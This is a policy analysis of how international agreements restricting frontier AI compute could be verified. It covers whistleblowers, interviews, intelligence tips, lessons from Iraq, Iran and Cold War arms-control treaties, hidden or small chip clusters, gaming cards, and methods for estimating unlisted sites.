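Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Five include whistleblower protection, four include interviews and other human sources, and only two include signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications. Whistleblower programmes are popular partly because they need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think human sources could be ready in less than a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) informally ranks ways to find covert AI projects by cost and benefit, and puts whistleblowers first.

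The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists construction and maintenance crews, security guards, suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff as people who might know about undeclared chips. The formula for sampling serial numbers also applies to people. If 200 people know about a site and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87 percent. That chance falls to 18 percent if the state lets only 20 people know, or if 200 know but careful vetting has cut each one's chance of reporting to 0.1 percent. These inputs are guesses, and colleagues' decisions are not really independent, but the calculation shows why a small, loyal team is hard to expose. Small sites, which satellites are less able to detect, also employ fewer people and so are less likely to produce a whistleblower.

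A would-be whistleblower needs a safe way to reach the inspectors. Encrypted messages may not help someone whose computer the state has compromised. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests that each state regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors have secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had talked. During the visit, employees could check the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. A technician might notice that the declaration omitted a hall she had wired, even if she hadn't known that anyone was hiding it.

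The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation, void any confidentiality contract that blocked such a report, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests rewards, modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A chip inspectorate might never collect a fine from a state, so it would need its own reward fund. In the earlier example, the 50,000 hidden chips cost $2 billion, so a reward of 1 percent of that would be $20 million. To discourage invented tips, the inspectorate could pay only for those it had confirmed independently.

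### Interviews

Interviews can reveal a violation even when nobody means to disclose it, because people who have agreed on a false story may differ on details. Inspectors could ask several technicians separately when the servers arrived and which halls they went into, then compare the answers with each other and with delivery papers.

Interviews work badly if the state is listening. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that Iraqi scientists had at first insisted on taping their interviews and keeping the tapes (*The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). The agency had recently obtained two private interviews but still worried about eavesdropping. It planned to ask for interviews outside Iraq, and asked other governments for access to Iraqi scientists who had emigrated. Former data-center staff living abroad could be equally useful to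 chip inspectors.

Scher proposes that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. That protects the researcher from foreign pressure, but a researcher who has witnessed concealment has most to fear from their own government, which would be present. Private interviews with an agreed list of questions seem a better compromise.

Lie detectors would add little at present. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, and favors sponsoring research into better methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does not recommend developing such methods, because governments could abuse them.

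### From a tip to a visit

The IAEA uses the term "third-party information" for what a state, organisation or individual volunteers about another state. This is a very small part of the information the agency works with, which includes about 700,000 entries a year from states' nuclear accounting reports. The IAEA does not act on any piece of information without thorough analysis, and it acknowledges that some third-party information has proved accurate and some has lacked credibility.

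Suppose a foreign intelligence agency tells a chip inspectorate that a cold-storage warehouse contains 5,000 unlisted H100s. The inspectorate could adapt the IAEA's practice as follows:

1. **Assess the source.** Inspectors ask how the informant knows, and whether the claim is technically plausible. Running 5,000 H100s takes at least 6 MW. If the warehouse has a 1 MW supply, either the tip is wrong or most of the chips are idle.
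2. **Look for a second, independent source.** A delivery driver's account or a server maker's invoice would count. A second agency's report would not count if both agencies had relied on the same informant.
3. **Ask the state to explain.** The IAEA always approaches the state first when it follows up third-party information, and in most cases this resolves the concern. The warehouse might already be on the register under an old address.
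4. **Request access.** Inspectors look for chips, and also for power cables, cooling pipes and marks on the floor where racks have stood.
5. **Record the result.** The file should include tips that proved wrong and tips that nobody could check. After several years, it would show how often each agency's tips had been right.

An empty warehouse would not prove the tip false, because someone could have trucked the servers away after the inspectorate asked for an explanation. For chips, inspectors would therefore do better to arrange access before asking for one. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of an inspection request. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it.

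Staff who handle tips also have to protect the people who provide them. The IAEA limits access to those who need the information for their work and keeps its safeguards network separate from its other systems. Analysts assigned to each country assess a tip together with everything else known about that country, and other officials review their conclusions.

### Forged papers and misread tubes in Iraq

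Before the American-led invasion of March 2003, several governments gave the IAEA documents about an alleged agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The agency questioned Iraq and Niger, and both denied the deal. It then obtained genuine correspondence from Niger and compared the format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect documents. ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", and outside experts agreed.

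The forgeries were crude. According to sources quoted by CNN (2003), one letter had a "childlike" version of the signature of Niger's president. Another, dated October 2000, had the signature of a man who had left office as foreign minister 14 years earlier. American and British intelligence still failed to spot the forgeries. Receiving the papers from several governments did not make them more credible, because copies of one forged file count as a single source.

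The claim about the aluminium tubes was a different kind of error, because Iraq really had tried to buy large quantities of high-strength tubes, 81 mm in diameter. The Bush administration claimed they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and the president said so in two major speeches (Warrick, 2003, *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*). Iraq said they were for rockets.

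The IAEA tested Iraq's explanation against design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and interviews. The required precision of the tubes was based on measurements Iraqi engineers made before 1987 on a few imported rockets. Later committees changed the specification as they struggled to copy the design. A team of centrifuge specialists concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for enrichment, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

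It was a mistake to infer the purpose of Iraq's aluminum tubes from the secrecy of their purchase. Iraq had evaded sanctions to buy many goods, so secrecy revealed little about what a purchase was for. The inspectors did well to look for records of how the buyer had planned to use the tubes. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake about a secret purchase of cooling equipment.

ElBaradei also reported that, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began 13 days later, which shows that inspectors can reject a false claim in time and still fail to persuade the governments that made it.

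### A secret plant in Iran

*Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) recounts how American intelligence revealed in 2009 that Iran had secretly built an enrichment plant at Fordow. American agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq and right about Iran within seven years, so an agency's general reputation is a poor guide to whether any one tip is right.

The Fordow claim was also easier to test because it concerned a building that inspectors could visit, whereas the claim about the tubes concerned what Iraq intended to do with them. A chip inspectorate should probably give priority to tips that include an address, because a visit can quickly confirm them or rule them out, even if they are no more reliable than other tips.

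A large collection of documents gives inspectors more details to check than a few loose papers. In 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Iran and took 55,000 pages and 183 discs containing another 55,000 files from the country's nuclear archive. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank, reports that American and British intelligence officials considered the files genuine. Both governments are friendly to Israel, so inspectors would still have to compare the names, dates and places in the files with what they knew from other sources.

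### Objections to relying on intelligence

States share intelligence selectively, passing on what embarrasses rivals and keeping quiet about friends. They may also blur a photograph to hide what their satellites can do, and Hibbs points out that such degraded evidence is harder to authenticate. These problems matter less if inspectors use a tip only to decide where to look. If inspectors then find 5,000 chips, the chips are the evidence, and they no longer need to authenticate the photograph.

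That works only if inspectors can get in without first proving their case. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice challenge inspections at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, but no state has ever requested one. The MIRI draft is weaker on paper because it requires "credible information" and the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Under that rule, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

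A rival might also plant false leads to waste the inspectors' time or expose a military site. The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, so five false leads could use up a quarter of the allowance. Records of each intelligence agency's past accuracy would help inspectors judge which leads to trust. Inspectors could also mix randomly chosen sites with those suggested by tips, which would make it harder for the inspected state to identify the informants.

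Some governments regard the use of intelligence in inspections as cover for spying. Russian diplomats have called the IAEA's approach "intelligence-driven", and in 2012 Iran's ambassador accused Western countries of using it to enter the "national security domain" of other states. In June 2020 the IAEA's board called on Iran to let inspectors into sites they had asked to see. According to Russia in Global Affairs, Iran answered that papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services did not oblige it to consider such requests.

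The fear is reasonable, since a visit to a secret data center could reveal military work as well as chips. Under the MIRI draft, the inspected state helps approve the inspection team, which may pass on only findings relevant to the agreement. Publication needs limits too. One set of IAEA safeguards rules, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), lets the board publish summary lists, but publishing anything more requires the consent of every state directly concerned. Such rules do not stop leaks. In 2012 officials from a country hostile to Iran's nuclear programme gave the Associated Press a document that, Hibbs concluded, the IAEA had probably already seen.

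States with weak intelligence agencies can't check a tip for themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that they could rely on the rivalry between the strongest parties, trusting the United States and China to watch each other. This would probably work for those two countries' declarations, but it offers less assurance about a smaller state that one of them wants to protect. An international agency with its own spies would be more even-handed, but few governments would accept the added risk of espionage.

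The MIRI draft gives the United States and China separate verification efforts, so that neither has to accept the other's judgement. It also requires the agreement's technical body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to both governments. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the draft's promise to protect whistleblowers. If a Chinese technician reported a hidden data center, the Chinese government would receive the report, and even without a name, the details might identify the technician. A workable treaty would have to exempt whistleblowers' reports from this requirement, at least until inspectors had reached the site and the informant was safe.

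## How could chips be hidden or moved before the declaration date, and what would show it?

An inspectorate is weakest in the months before the declaration date, because every government knows from the negotiations that a count is coming, but nobody has the right to monitor the chips until the agreement takes effect. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip is tracked under an agreement, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when a state joins. A state that meant to cheat would therefore have most to gain from moving chips before it joins.

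This period can last years. Talks on a treaty to limit conventional forces in Europe opened in March 1989, and inspections began 40 months later, in July 1992. At its recent growth rate, the computing capacity that chip makers sell each quarter would more than quadruple in 20 months, so a chip agreement that took as long as the treaty would also start from a badly outdated list.

### Tanks beyond the Urals

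Twenty-two NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 19 November 1990. It limited their tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and required them to destroy or convert any excess. Equipment east of the Urals did not count, so the Soviet Union could reduce the number of tanks it had to destroy by moving surplus ones there before signature.

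The table shows what crossed between January 1989 and signature, according to the Soviet Union's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). The last row uses a Russian general's figures, as reported by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group.

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved east of the Urals | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | 57,300 |
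| of which: to military units in the east | 8,000 | 11,200 | 1,600 | 20,800 |
| of which: to storage | 8,400 | 4,700 | 16,400 | 29,500 |
| of which: for replacement and repair | – | – | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Pledged in June 1991 for destruction or conversion by the end of 1995 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 14,500 |
| Actually destroyed by November 1995 | 1,141 | 608 | 2,709 | 4,458 |

According to *The CFE Treaty*, a report for the US Congress (Lowenthal 1992), the transfers reduced the number of weapons the Soviet Union would have to destroy or convert from 74,000 in January 1990 to 18,840.

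The transfers were legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty. The United States had also moved equipment out of the area, including 700 tanks for Egypt. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), the Soviet Union was cutting its forces and had agreed to leave Eastern Europe, but its defence establishment also wanted to avoid destroying the equipment. Chip inspectors should expect the same ambiguity about motives, since companies often relocate, resell and retire chips for ordinary reasons.

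### How other states found out

Much of the information came from the Soviet Union itself. In October 1990 the chief of its general staff described many of the movements at a press conference in Washington, and its foreign minister listed the equipment in a letter to the American secretary of state. The day before signing, all the parties exchanged detailed data in Vienna, which let other governments compare the Soviet figures with earlier ones.

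*Over my dead body!* reports that Soviet holdings of tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles in the treaty area fell by 77,910 between July 1988 and November 1990, from 141,780 to 63,870. That is about 20,600 more than the Soviet Union said it had moved east. For tanks, at least, the figures roughly match. The number fell by 20,886, of which 16,400 had gone east, and Soviet diplomats said their army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 others.

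American intelligence agencies first thought that the Soviet Union had left as many as 40,000 items out of its declaration, but they had cut that estimate to 17,000 by July 1991, according to *Moscow's CFE Data Proves to Be False*. One senator's additional views, published with the report of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, put the gap at about 18,000. According to the senator, analysts reportedly reached the lower figure by estimating what each military unit west of the Urals held, although much of it was in sheds, and then counting the equipment at depots in the east, where most of it stood in the open.

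Part of the dispute was about where certain weapons had been on 19 November. If they were still west of the Urals that day, the Soviet Union should have declared them. The CIA's acting director testified that some had reached their destinations east of the Urals about a month after signature. But the agencies could not establish where the weapons had started from, so they could not say whether these movements broke the treaty. In December 1991 President Bush nevertheless reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty by declaring too little equipment.

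A smaller declaration also meant fewer inspections. The Soviet Union listed fewer than 1,000 units and sites for inspection, instead of the expected 1,500 or so. According to *Inspections and Verification*, other states could inspect 20 percent of a country's listed units and sites in the treaty's first 120 days. The shorter list therefore cut the maximum number of inspections from about 300 to fewer than 200. A chip agreement could avoid this by basing the number of inspections on an outside estimate of the state's stock.

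### A settlement without inspectors

The United States withheld the treaty from the Senate until the Soviet Union made concessions. In June 1991 the Soviet Union pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons east of the Urals, about a quarter of what it had moved. It promised to leave enough visible evidence for others to confirm the destruction, but did not accept inspections in that region.

Six weeks before the deadline at the end of 1995, Russia had destroyed 31 percent of the total and said it could not afford to finish. General Dmitri Kharchenko argued that the remaining weapons posed no threat because bad weather and neglect had ruined them, according to *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*. In 1996 the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia agreed to display weather-damaged tanks with their hatches and engine covers open, and to let foreign experts examine them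 before scrapping.

The Senate committee thought the only practical way to prevent the transfers would have been to negotiate faster. A chip agreement could also count stocks as of an earlier date, which would make late transfers less useful.

### What would contradict a declaration

The table lists four ways chips could drop out of a declaration, with evidence that would conflict with each. The entries are judgements.

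| What happened to the chips | Evidence that would conflict with the declaration | Ordinary explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Past power use; bills to customers who rented the chips; insurance lists | The chips were waiting for a new building |
| Transfer abroad | Freight papers; the receiving state's declaration; payments for remote use of the chips | A genuine sale |
| Transfer to an exempt body | The original invoice; the last owner's disposal entry; unchanged power use at the same site | The body had bought the chips before talks began |
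| False claim of scrapping | No recycler's receipt; no loss in the accounts; a later repair request for the same serial number | The owner kept poor records |

Unlike Soviet tank depots, crated chips would not show up in satellite photographs. But chips that have already been used leave records. If a cloud company billed customers for 20,000 H100s in July and declared 12,000 in October, it would have to account for the other 8,000.

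Moving chips abroad before the declaration date would have a precedent in the 1987 INF Treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 SS-23 missiles, but another 72 were in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria (Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). The Soviet Union had not declared those 72, and said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. They made up 23 percent of the 311 missiles, yet the United States learned of them only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own.

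The INF Treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, which left room to argue about missiles that an ally held. American negotiators had not asked about those, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that the United States controlled jointly with West Germany. Chip negotiators would have to ask about chips that a state's companies own or use abroad, even if companies from their own country do the same.

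The CFE dispute was also about which forces were exempt. The Soviet Union had reassigned army equipment to its naval infantry and coastal defence forces, and argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) lists 3,738 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces in these two forces. All the other parties rejected the argument. In the settlement, Moscow promised to cut its other forces by an equal amount and accepted that equipment in the treaty area counted "irrespective of assignment". But it kept an exemption for about 1,700 armoured vehicles belonging to its rocket forces, which the parties agreed to treat as internal security equipment.

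A chip agreement could count every chip regardless of its owner. Armies and intelligence agencies would object to visits, so the parties might agree to let inspectors read serial numbers but see nothing else. If the parties exempted these organizations altogether, a state could lawfully transfer any number of chips to them the day before the declaration.

If an owner really scrapped a large number of chips, its accounts should show the loss. For example, an owner that paid $2 billion for 50,000 chips and scrapped them two years into an expected five-year life should have recorded a loss of about $1.2 billion, less whatever the recycler paid. Inspectors could also compare the claim with the owner's past behaviour. If a company that used to retire 2 percent of its chips a year scrapped 10 percent in three months because it had bought a newer model, it should have invoices for the replacements.

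### Counting from an earlier date

An agreement could require each state to declare its stock on two dates: the declaration date, and a reference date from before the talks became serious. The state would also report everything it had acquired, transferred or scrapped in between. Here is how this might expose the 50,000 hidden chips in the earlier example:

480,000 on the reference date + 90,000 acquired − 20,000 exported or scrapped = 550,000

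If the state declares only 500,000, it has to explain the difference. The Soviet figures for July 1988 unintentionally served the same purpose, because other governments could compare them with the 1990 declaration. Negotiators could choose a past reference date that nobody had foreseen. The end of a company accounting year would be convenient, since audited accounts should exist for that day.

One drawback of an early reference date is that owners may have lost records or gone out of business since then. An early date also covers less of the stock. If total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a date one year back covers 40 percent of today's capacity, and a date two years back covers only 16 percent. Recent purchases would make up the rest, so inspectors would still depend heavily on suppliers' sales records. A date one or two years before the talks seems a reasonable compromise.

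The parties would also have to decide what happens when a state cannot prove that it exported or scrapped a chip. They could count the chip as still in the state's possession and deduct it from any permitted total. The senator who objected to the Soviet data similarly argued that Moscow should have to destroy 37,670 items instead of 19,670, because American intelligence had found about 18,000 that Moscow had not declared. The committee adopted a milder condition that required the US government to seek clarification and further reductions. A presumption against the state would be fairer if it allowed a margin for ordinary losses, since some owners will have kept poor records in good faith.

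Destruction should be easier to prove for chips than for tanks. Owners could keep dead chips in a warehouse until inspectors had read a sample of the serial numbers and watched a recycler shred the chips. Serial numbers would also prevent a state from substituting other chips for the ones it had promised to destroy. Lowenthal notes that the 1991 settlement let the Soviet Union keep some of the modern weapons it had moved and destroy older ones instead. A state that promised to destroy 10,000 chips without identifying them could scrap its slowest models.

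A freeze would help in the last weeks before the count by barring owners, from an agreed day, from moving chips between sites without notifying the other parties. Under such a rule, any unannounced Soviet shipment would have been a breach, so American agencies would not have needed to know where the late shipments had started. A complete ban on movements would stop repairs and leave new data centers empty, so the parties would have to allow notified deliveries. They would also need to monitor the freeze, because otherwise it would mainly restrain honest states.

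### How soon could inspectors start?

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately because they need no new technology. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to ensure that declared chips stay there. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring features for them.

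Whether inspectors could work quickly depends on the size of the clusters. The CFE rules allowed just under 200 inspections of Soviet units and sites in 120 days, or about 1.7 a day. At that pace, inspectors could visit all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database of large data centers in about two months. At a site with 50,000 chips in 6,250 eight-chip servers, ten inspectors would need between ten and eleven hours to count the chips, at one minute per server.

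A timetable of about 100 days therefore looks realistic for the largest sites, provided that the inspectorate has already hired its staff and agreed on the rules of access. It looks much less realistic for smaller sites. Inspecting a million H100e in clusters of 1,000 would take 1,000 visits, or 20 months at the CFE pace. In clusters of 100, it would take more than 16 years. An agreement could sensibly begin with the largest clusters and leave most of the smaller ones to each government's own search, with inspectors checking a sample.

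### Is hiding chips worth the cost?

Hiding chips is expensive for a state. Depreciated over five years, the 50,000 chips in the example would lose $400 million of book value a year while earning nothing in storage. They would probably deteriorate less in a dry warehouse than Soviet tanks did outdoors, but newer models would soon outperform them.

Running the chips in secret would also require tens of megawatts of power, technicians who might talk, and spare parts that the maker would be unlikely to supply. Failures would gradually reduce the stock, though perhaps not by much. If 5 percent failed each year, the state would still have about 43,000 chips after three years.

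Under an agreement seeking only a rough balance between two states, a hidden stock of 9 percent might be tolerable, and its share would shrink as both states bought newer chips. General Colin Powell applied a similarly loose standard to the CFE treaty. He told the Senate committee that a secret return of 15,000 Soviet weapons to the treaty area would be militarily significant. That was almost a quarter of the tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles the Soviet Union had declared there.

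An agreement that halts large training runs would need a far stricter standard. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach the training limit in their draft agreement in about 12 days, and match the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, in about seven weeks. An owner of 50,000 hidden H100s who lost 98 percent of them would still have 1,000, enough to break the limit within two weeks.

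## Must small clusters and consumer graphics cards be found?

A thousand H100s fill only 125 eight-chip servers. A search for large sites would probably miss a cluster of that size, along with many smaller ones at universities, hospitals, engineering firms and small cloud companies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s. Many presumably have no AI chips, so inspectors would have to check many buildings to find a few clusters. Workstations with two or four AI chips and home computers with gaming graphics cards are smaller still.

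### How many gaming cards equal a cluster?

Nvidia's flagship gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, performs up to 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion, so one card equals 0.42 H100e. But the card reaches that speed only if it keeps its running totals in a 16-bit format. Training usually needs more precise 32-bit totals, which halve the card's speed to 419 trillion operations per second, or 0.21 H100e.

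| Cluster size | RTX 5090s needed at 0.42 H100e each | RTX 5090s needed at 0.21 H100e each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 38 | 76 |
| 100 H100e | 236 | 472 |
| 1,000 H100e | 2,360 | 4,720 |

A gaming café or a film-effects studio could easily own 38 cards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, a ratio that fits the previous model, the RTX 4090. It warns that inspectors verifying how a country uses tens of AI chips would also have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards.

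### Why speed alone is misleading

During training, chips have to hold the model and a lot of intermediate data in memory. An RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory and an H100 has 80 GB, so a large model has to be split across more gaming cards, which then have to exchange data constantly. Their connections are slow for this. Each card's connection to the rest of the computer carries about 128 GB per second, counting both directions, while Nvidia lists 1,800 GB per second for the links between its Blackwell Ultra data-center chips. Thirty-eight gaming cards would therefore train a large model much more slowly than 16 H100s, although the two groups have the same rated computing capacity. The cards would also draw about 22 kW, twice as much as the H100s.

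Operations per second can also understate a cluster's usefulness for training. Some older AI chips have as much memory as an H100 but are much slower, so a threshold based only on speed lets an owner leave a lot of memory unregistered. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft agreement's threshold now includes a memory limit of 1,280 GB for this reason. MIRI calculates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and forces the owner to use five times as many sites.

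The memory limit could also cover gaming cards. Forty-one RTX 5090s have 1,312 GB of memory in total, just enough to require registration. The draft's definition uses the term "accelerator memory", but MIRI describes the limit as applying to high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards don't have. Negotiators would have to choose which kind of memory counts.

### How the draft chose 16 H100e

The threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues depends on how long a cluster would take to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations:

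time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations (10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 63 million seconds). The table gives the draft's figures for other cluster sizes, with its expected date for governments to have registered clusters of each size.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Days to 10²² operations (monitoring begins) | Days to 10²⁴ operations (prohibited above this) | Expected registration |
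|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 | 11,691 | Never |

A cluster just below the threshold could exceed the monitoring level in about a week, but would have to run continuously for two years to reach the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues consider such a long run impractical enough to leave these clusters unregistered. They also wanted to spare hobbyists from registration, since very few own $500,000 worth of chips. They accept that the threshold may have to fall, for example to 8 H100e, which is equivalent to only 19 RTX 5090s at the card's faster rating.

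A less strict training limit would allow a higher reporting threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ operations. One would start to regulate clusters at roughly 100 H100s, the other at roughly 1,000. On the draft's assumptions, 1,000 H100s would take 32 years to reach 10²⁷ operations.

The draft's timelines conflict. Article V gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold, but by the appendix's estimate, the search for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e would take two years. On that timetable, even an honest government would file an incomplete register and be in breach for more than a year.

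### Do a few sites hold most of the chips?

Scher and colleagues expect governments to register most chips quickly, even though most clusters will take longer. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern with many small clusters and a few enormous ones:

share of clusters larger than x = (smallest size ÷ x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly large clusters become rare. If α is 1, clusters above 1,000 H100e are ten times as common as clusters above 10,000. The next table shows the effect of α for clusters between 16 and 200,000 H100e, using exponents chosen only for illustration.

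| α | Share of clusters above 1,000 H100e | Share of all capacity in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 1.6% | 56% |

In every row, a small minority of clusters holds most of the capacity. But clusters of 1,000 H100e or fewer hold 6 to 44 percent of it, depending on the row, and a government could not ignore 44 percent.

The data behind the draft's curve cannot narrow that range much. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiles 500 systems from public sources and estimates that these represent 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The dataset excludes systems that had less than 1 percent of the leading system's performance when they started up. By March 2025 that cut-off was about 2,000 H100e, so the curve is an extrapolation for recent clusters near the draft's threshold. Companies may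 also publicise only their largest systems, which would make capacity look more concentrated than it is.

Ownership figures give the draft some independent support. Seven companies held about 78 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, and Pilz and colleagues say such companies usually put thousands of chips in one data center. The draft is therefore probably right about the world as a whole. It is harder to tell whether it is right about China, where Pilz and colleagues found particularly few of the large companies' systems and sources sometimes report several sites as one.

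### Estimating the clusters that nobody has listed

Inspectors could estimate how many small clusters are missing in the same way as the smuggled stock, by comparing two incomplete lists. The method is called capture-recapture. Suppose one list, from distributors' sales records, has 400 sites with small clusters. Another, from repair companies, has 300, and 120 sites are on both. The sales list therefore includes 120 of the repair list's 300 sites, or 40 percent. If it also includes 40 percent of all sites, the total is

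400 × 300 ÷ 120 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different sites, which leaves 420 that are on neither.

The estimate is again reliable only if the two lists are independent, and real lists tend to find the same conspicuous sites. Suppose a country has 500 well-known sites and 1,000 obscure ones:

| | Well-known sites (500) | Obscure sites (1,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
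| On the sales list | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| On the repair list | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| On both | 108 | 12 | 120 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 1,000. But the true number is 1,500, and 920 sites are on neither list. The well-known sites inflate the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes a real case from 1998, when researchers used the overlap between six search engines to estimate the size of the web and warned that their figure was a lower bound. A later analysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find gave an estimate about 2.5 times as high.

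Poor matching causes the opposite error, making the estimate too high. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) compares two lists of restaurants, cafes and bars, and a hand check of a sample of apparently unmatched entries found that 33 percent were on both lists. If the same share of the 180 unmatched sites on the repair list were on both lists, the overlap would rise from 120 to 180 and the estimate would fall from 1,000 to 667. Inspectors should match sites by chip serial number where they can, since one university may appear under several names and addresses.

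Sometimes the two lists are not separate. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a database of aviation accidents, dropped a planned capture-recapture estimate because the comparison lists were already part of the database. A chip inspectorate would have the same problem if a ministry had copied its register from the distributors' files.

### Surveys and buy-backs

A random sample avoids the bias toward conspicuous sites, provided that inspectors have a full list to draw from. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) used this method to check a partial list of Slovak web domains. The study drew 10,000 domains at random from the official register of all 493,505. Only 2,254 of them were on the partial list, and the study examined the other 7,746 to learn what the list had missed. It could not repeat the check in the other countries it covered because their registries do not publish their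 lists.

For chips, the full list might be a business register or a utility's list of customers above a certain size. Suppose a country has 40,000 organisations that could plausibly own a cluster, and inspectors visit 1,000 at random and find that 20 have clusters above the threshold. That 2 percent rate implies about 800 clusters nationally, with a 95 percent range of roughly 450 to 1,150. Questionnaires would cost less, and inspectors could correct the answers by visiting some of the respondents. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) uses a similar correction to audit registers of rooftop solar panels. It measures the errors of an image-based count on a checked sample, then adjusts the whole count.

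Surveys are much better at detecting chips left undeclared through ignorance than chips deliberately concealed. If a state had hidden 50,000 chips at five of those 40,000 addresses, a sample of 1,000 would have an 88 percent chance of missing all five.

Buy-back schemes give owners a reason to come forward. Under the MIRI draft, a government could buy chips, or let owners keep using them remotely after moving them to a monitored site, perhaps with subsidised electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction. Scher and colleagues rate such schemes as very useful to governments searching for clusters of 100 H100e or fewer, but only somewhat useful to foreign verifiers. At about $31,000 per H100, buying 1,000 clusters of 50 chips each would cost about $1.6 billion. Offering more than the market price would attract chips from abroad. Inspectors could also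 check the serial numbers of the purchased chips against the register, as another sample.

### Could many small sites train one large model?

A few hundred university clusters running separate projects pose little threat to a limit on large training runs. Scher and Thiergart warn that such clusters matter if one developer can make them work together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research finding that start-ups had already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it was unclear whether such methods could keep up with the frontier.

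In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, MIRI researcher Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit with clusters too small to register, and that technical countermeasures alone would not prevent it. The simulation extrapolates far. The largest published training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the draft's limit, and most of the efficiency estimates come from much smaller experiments. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the figures above 10²⁶ operations very uncertain.

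Rahman and MIRI nevertheless expect that inspectors could catch such an operation by combining chip registers with whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work. MIRI assumes that the developer would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that someone would disclose the operation. Inspecting one site might also turn up evidence of the others.

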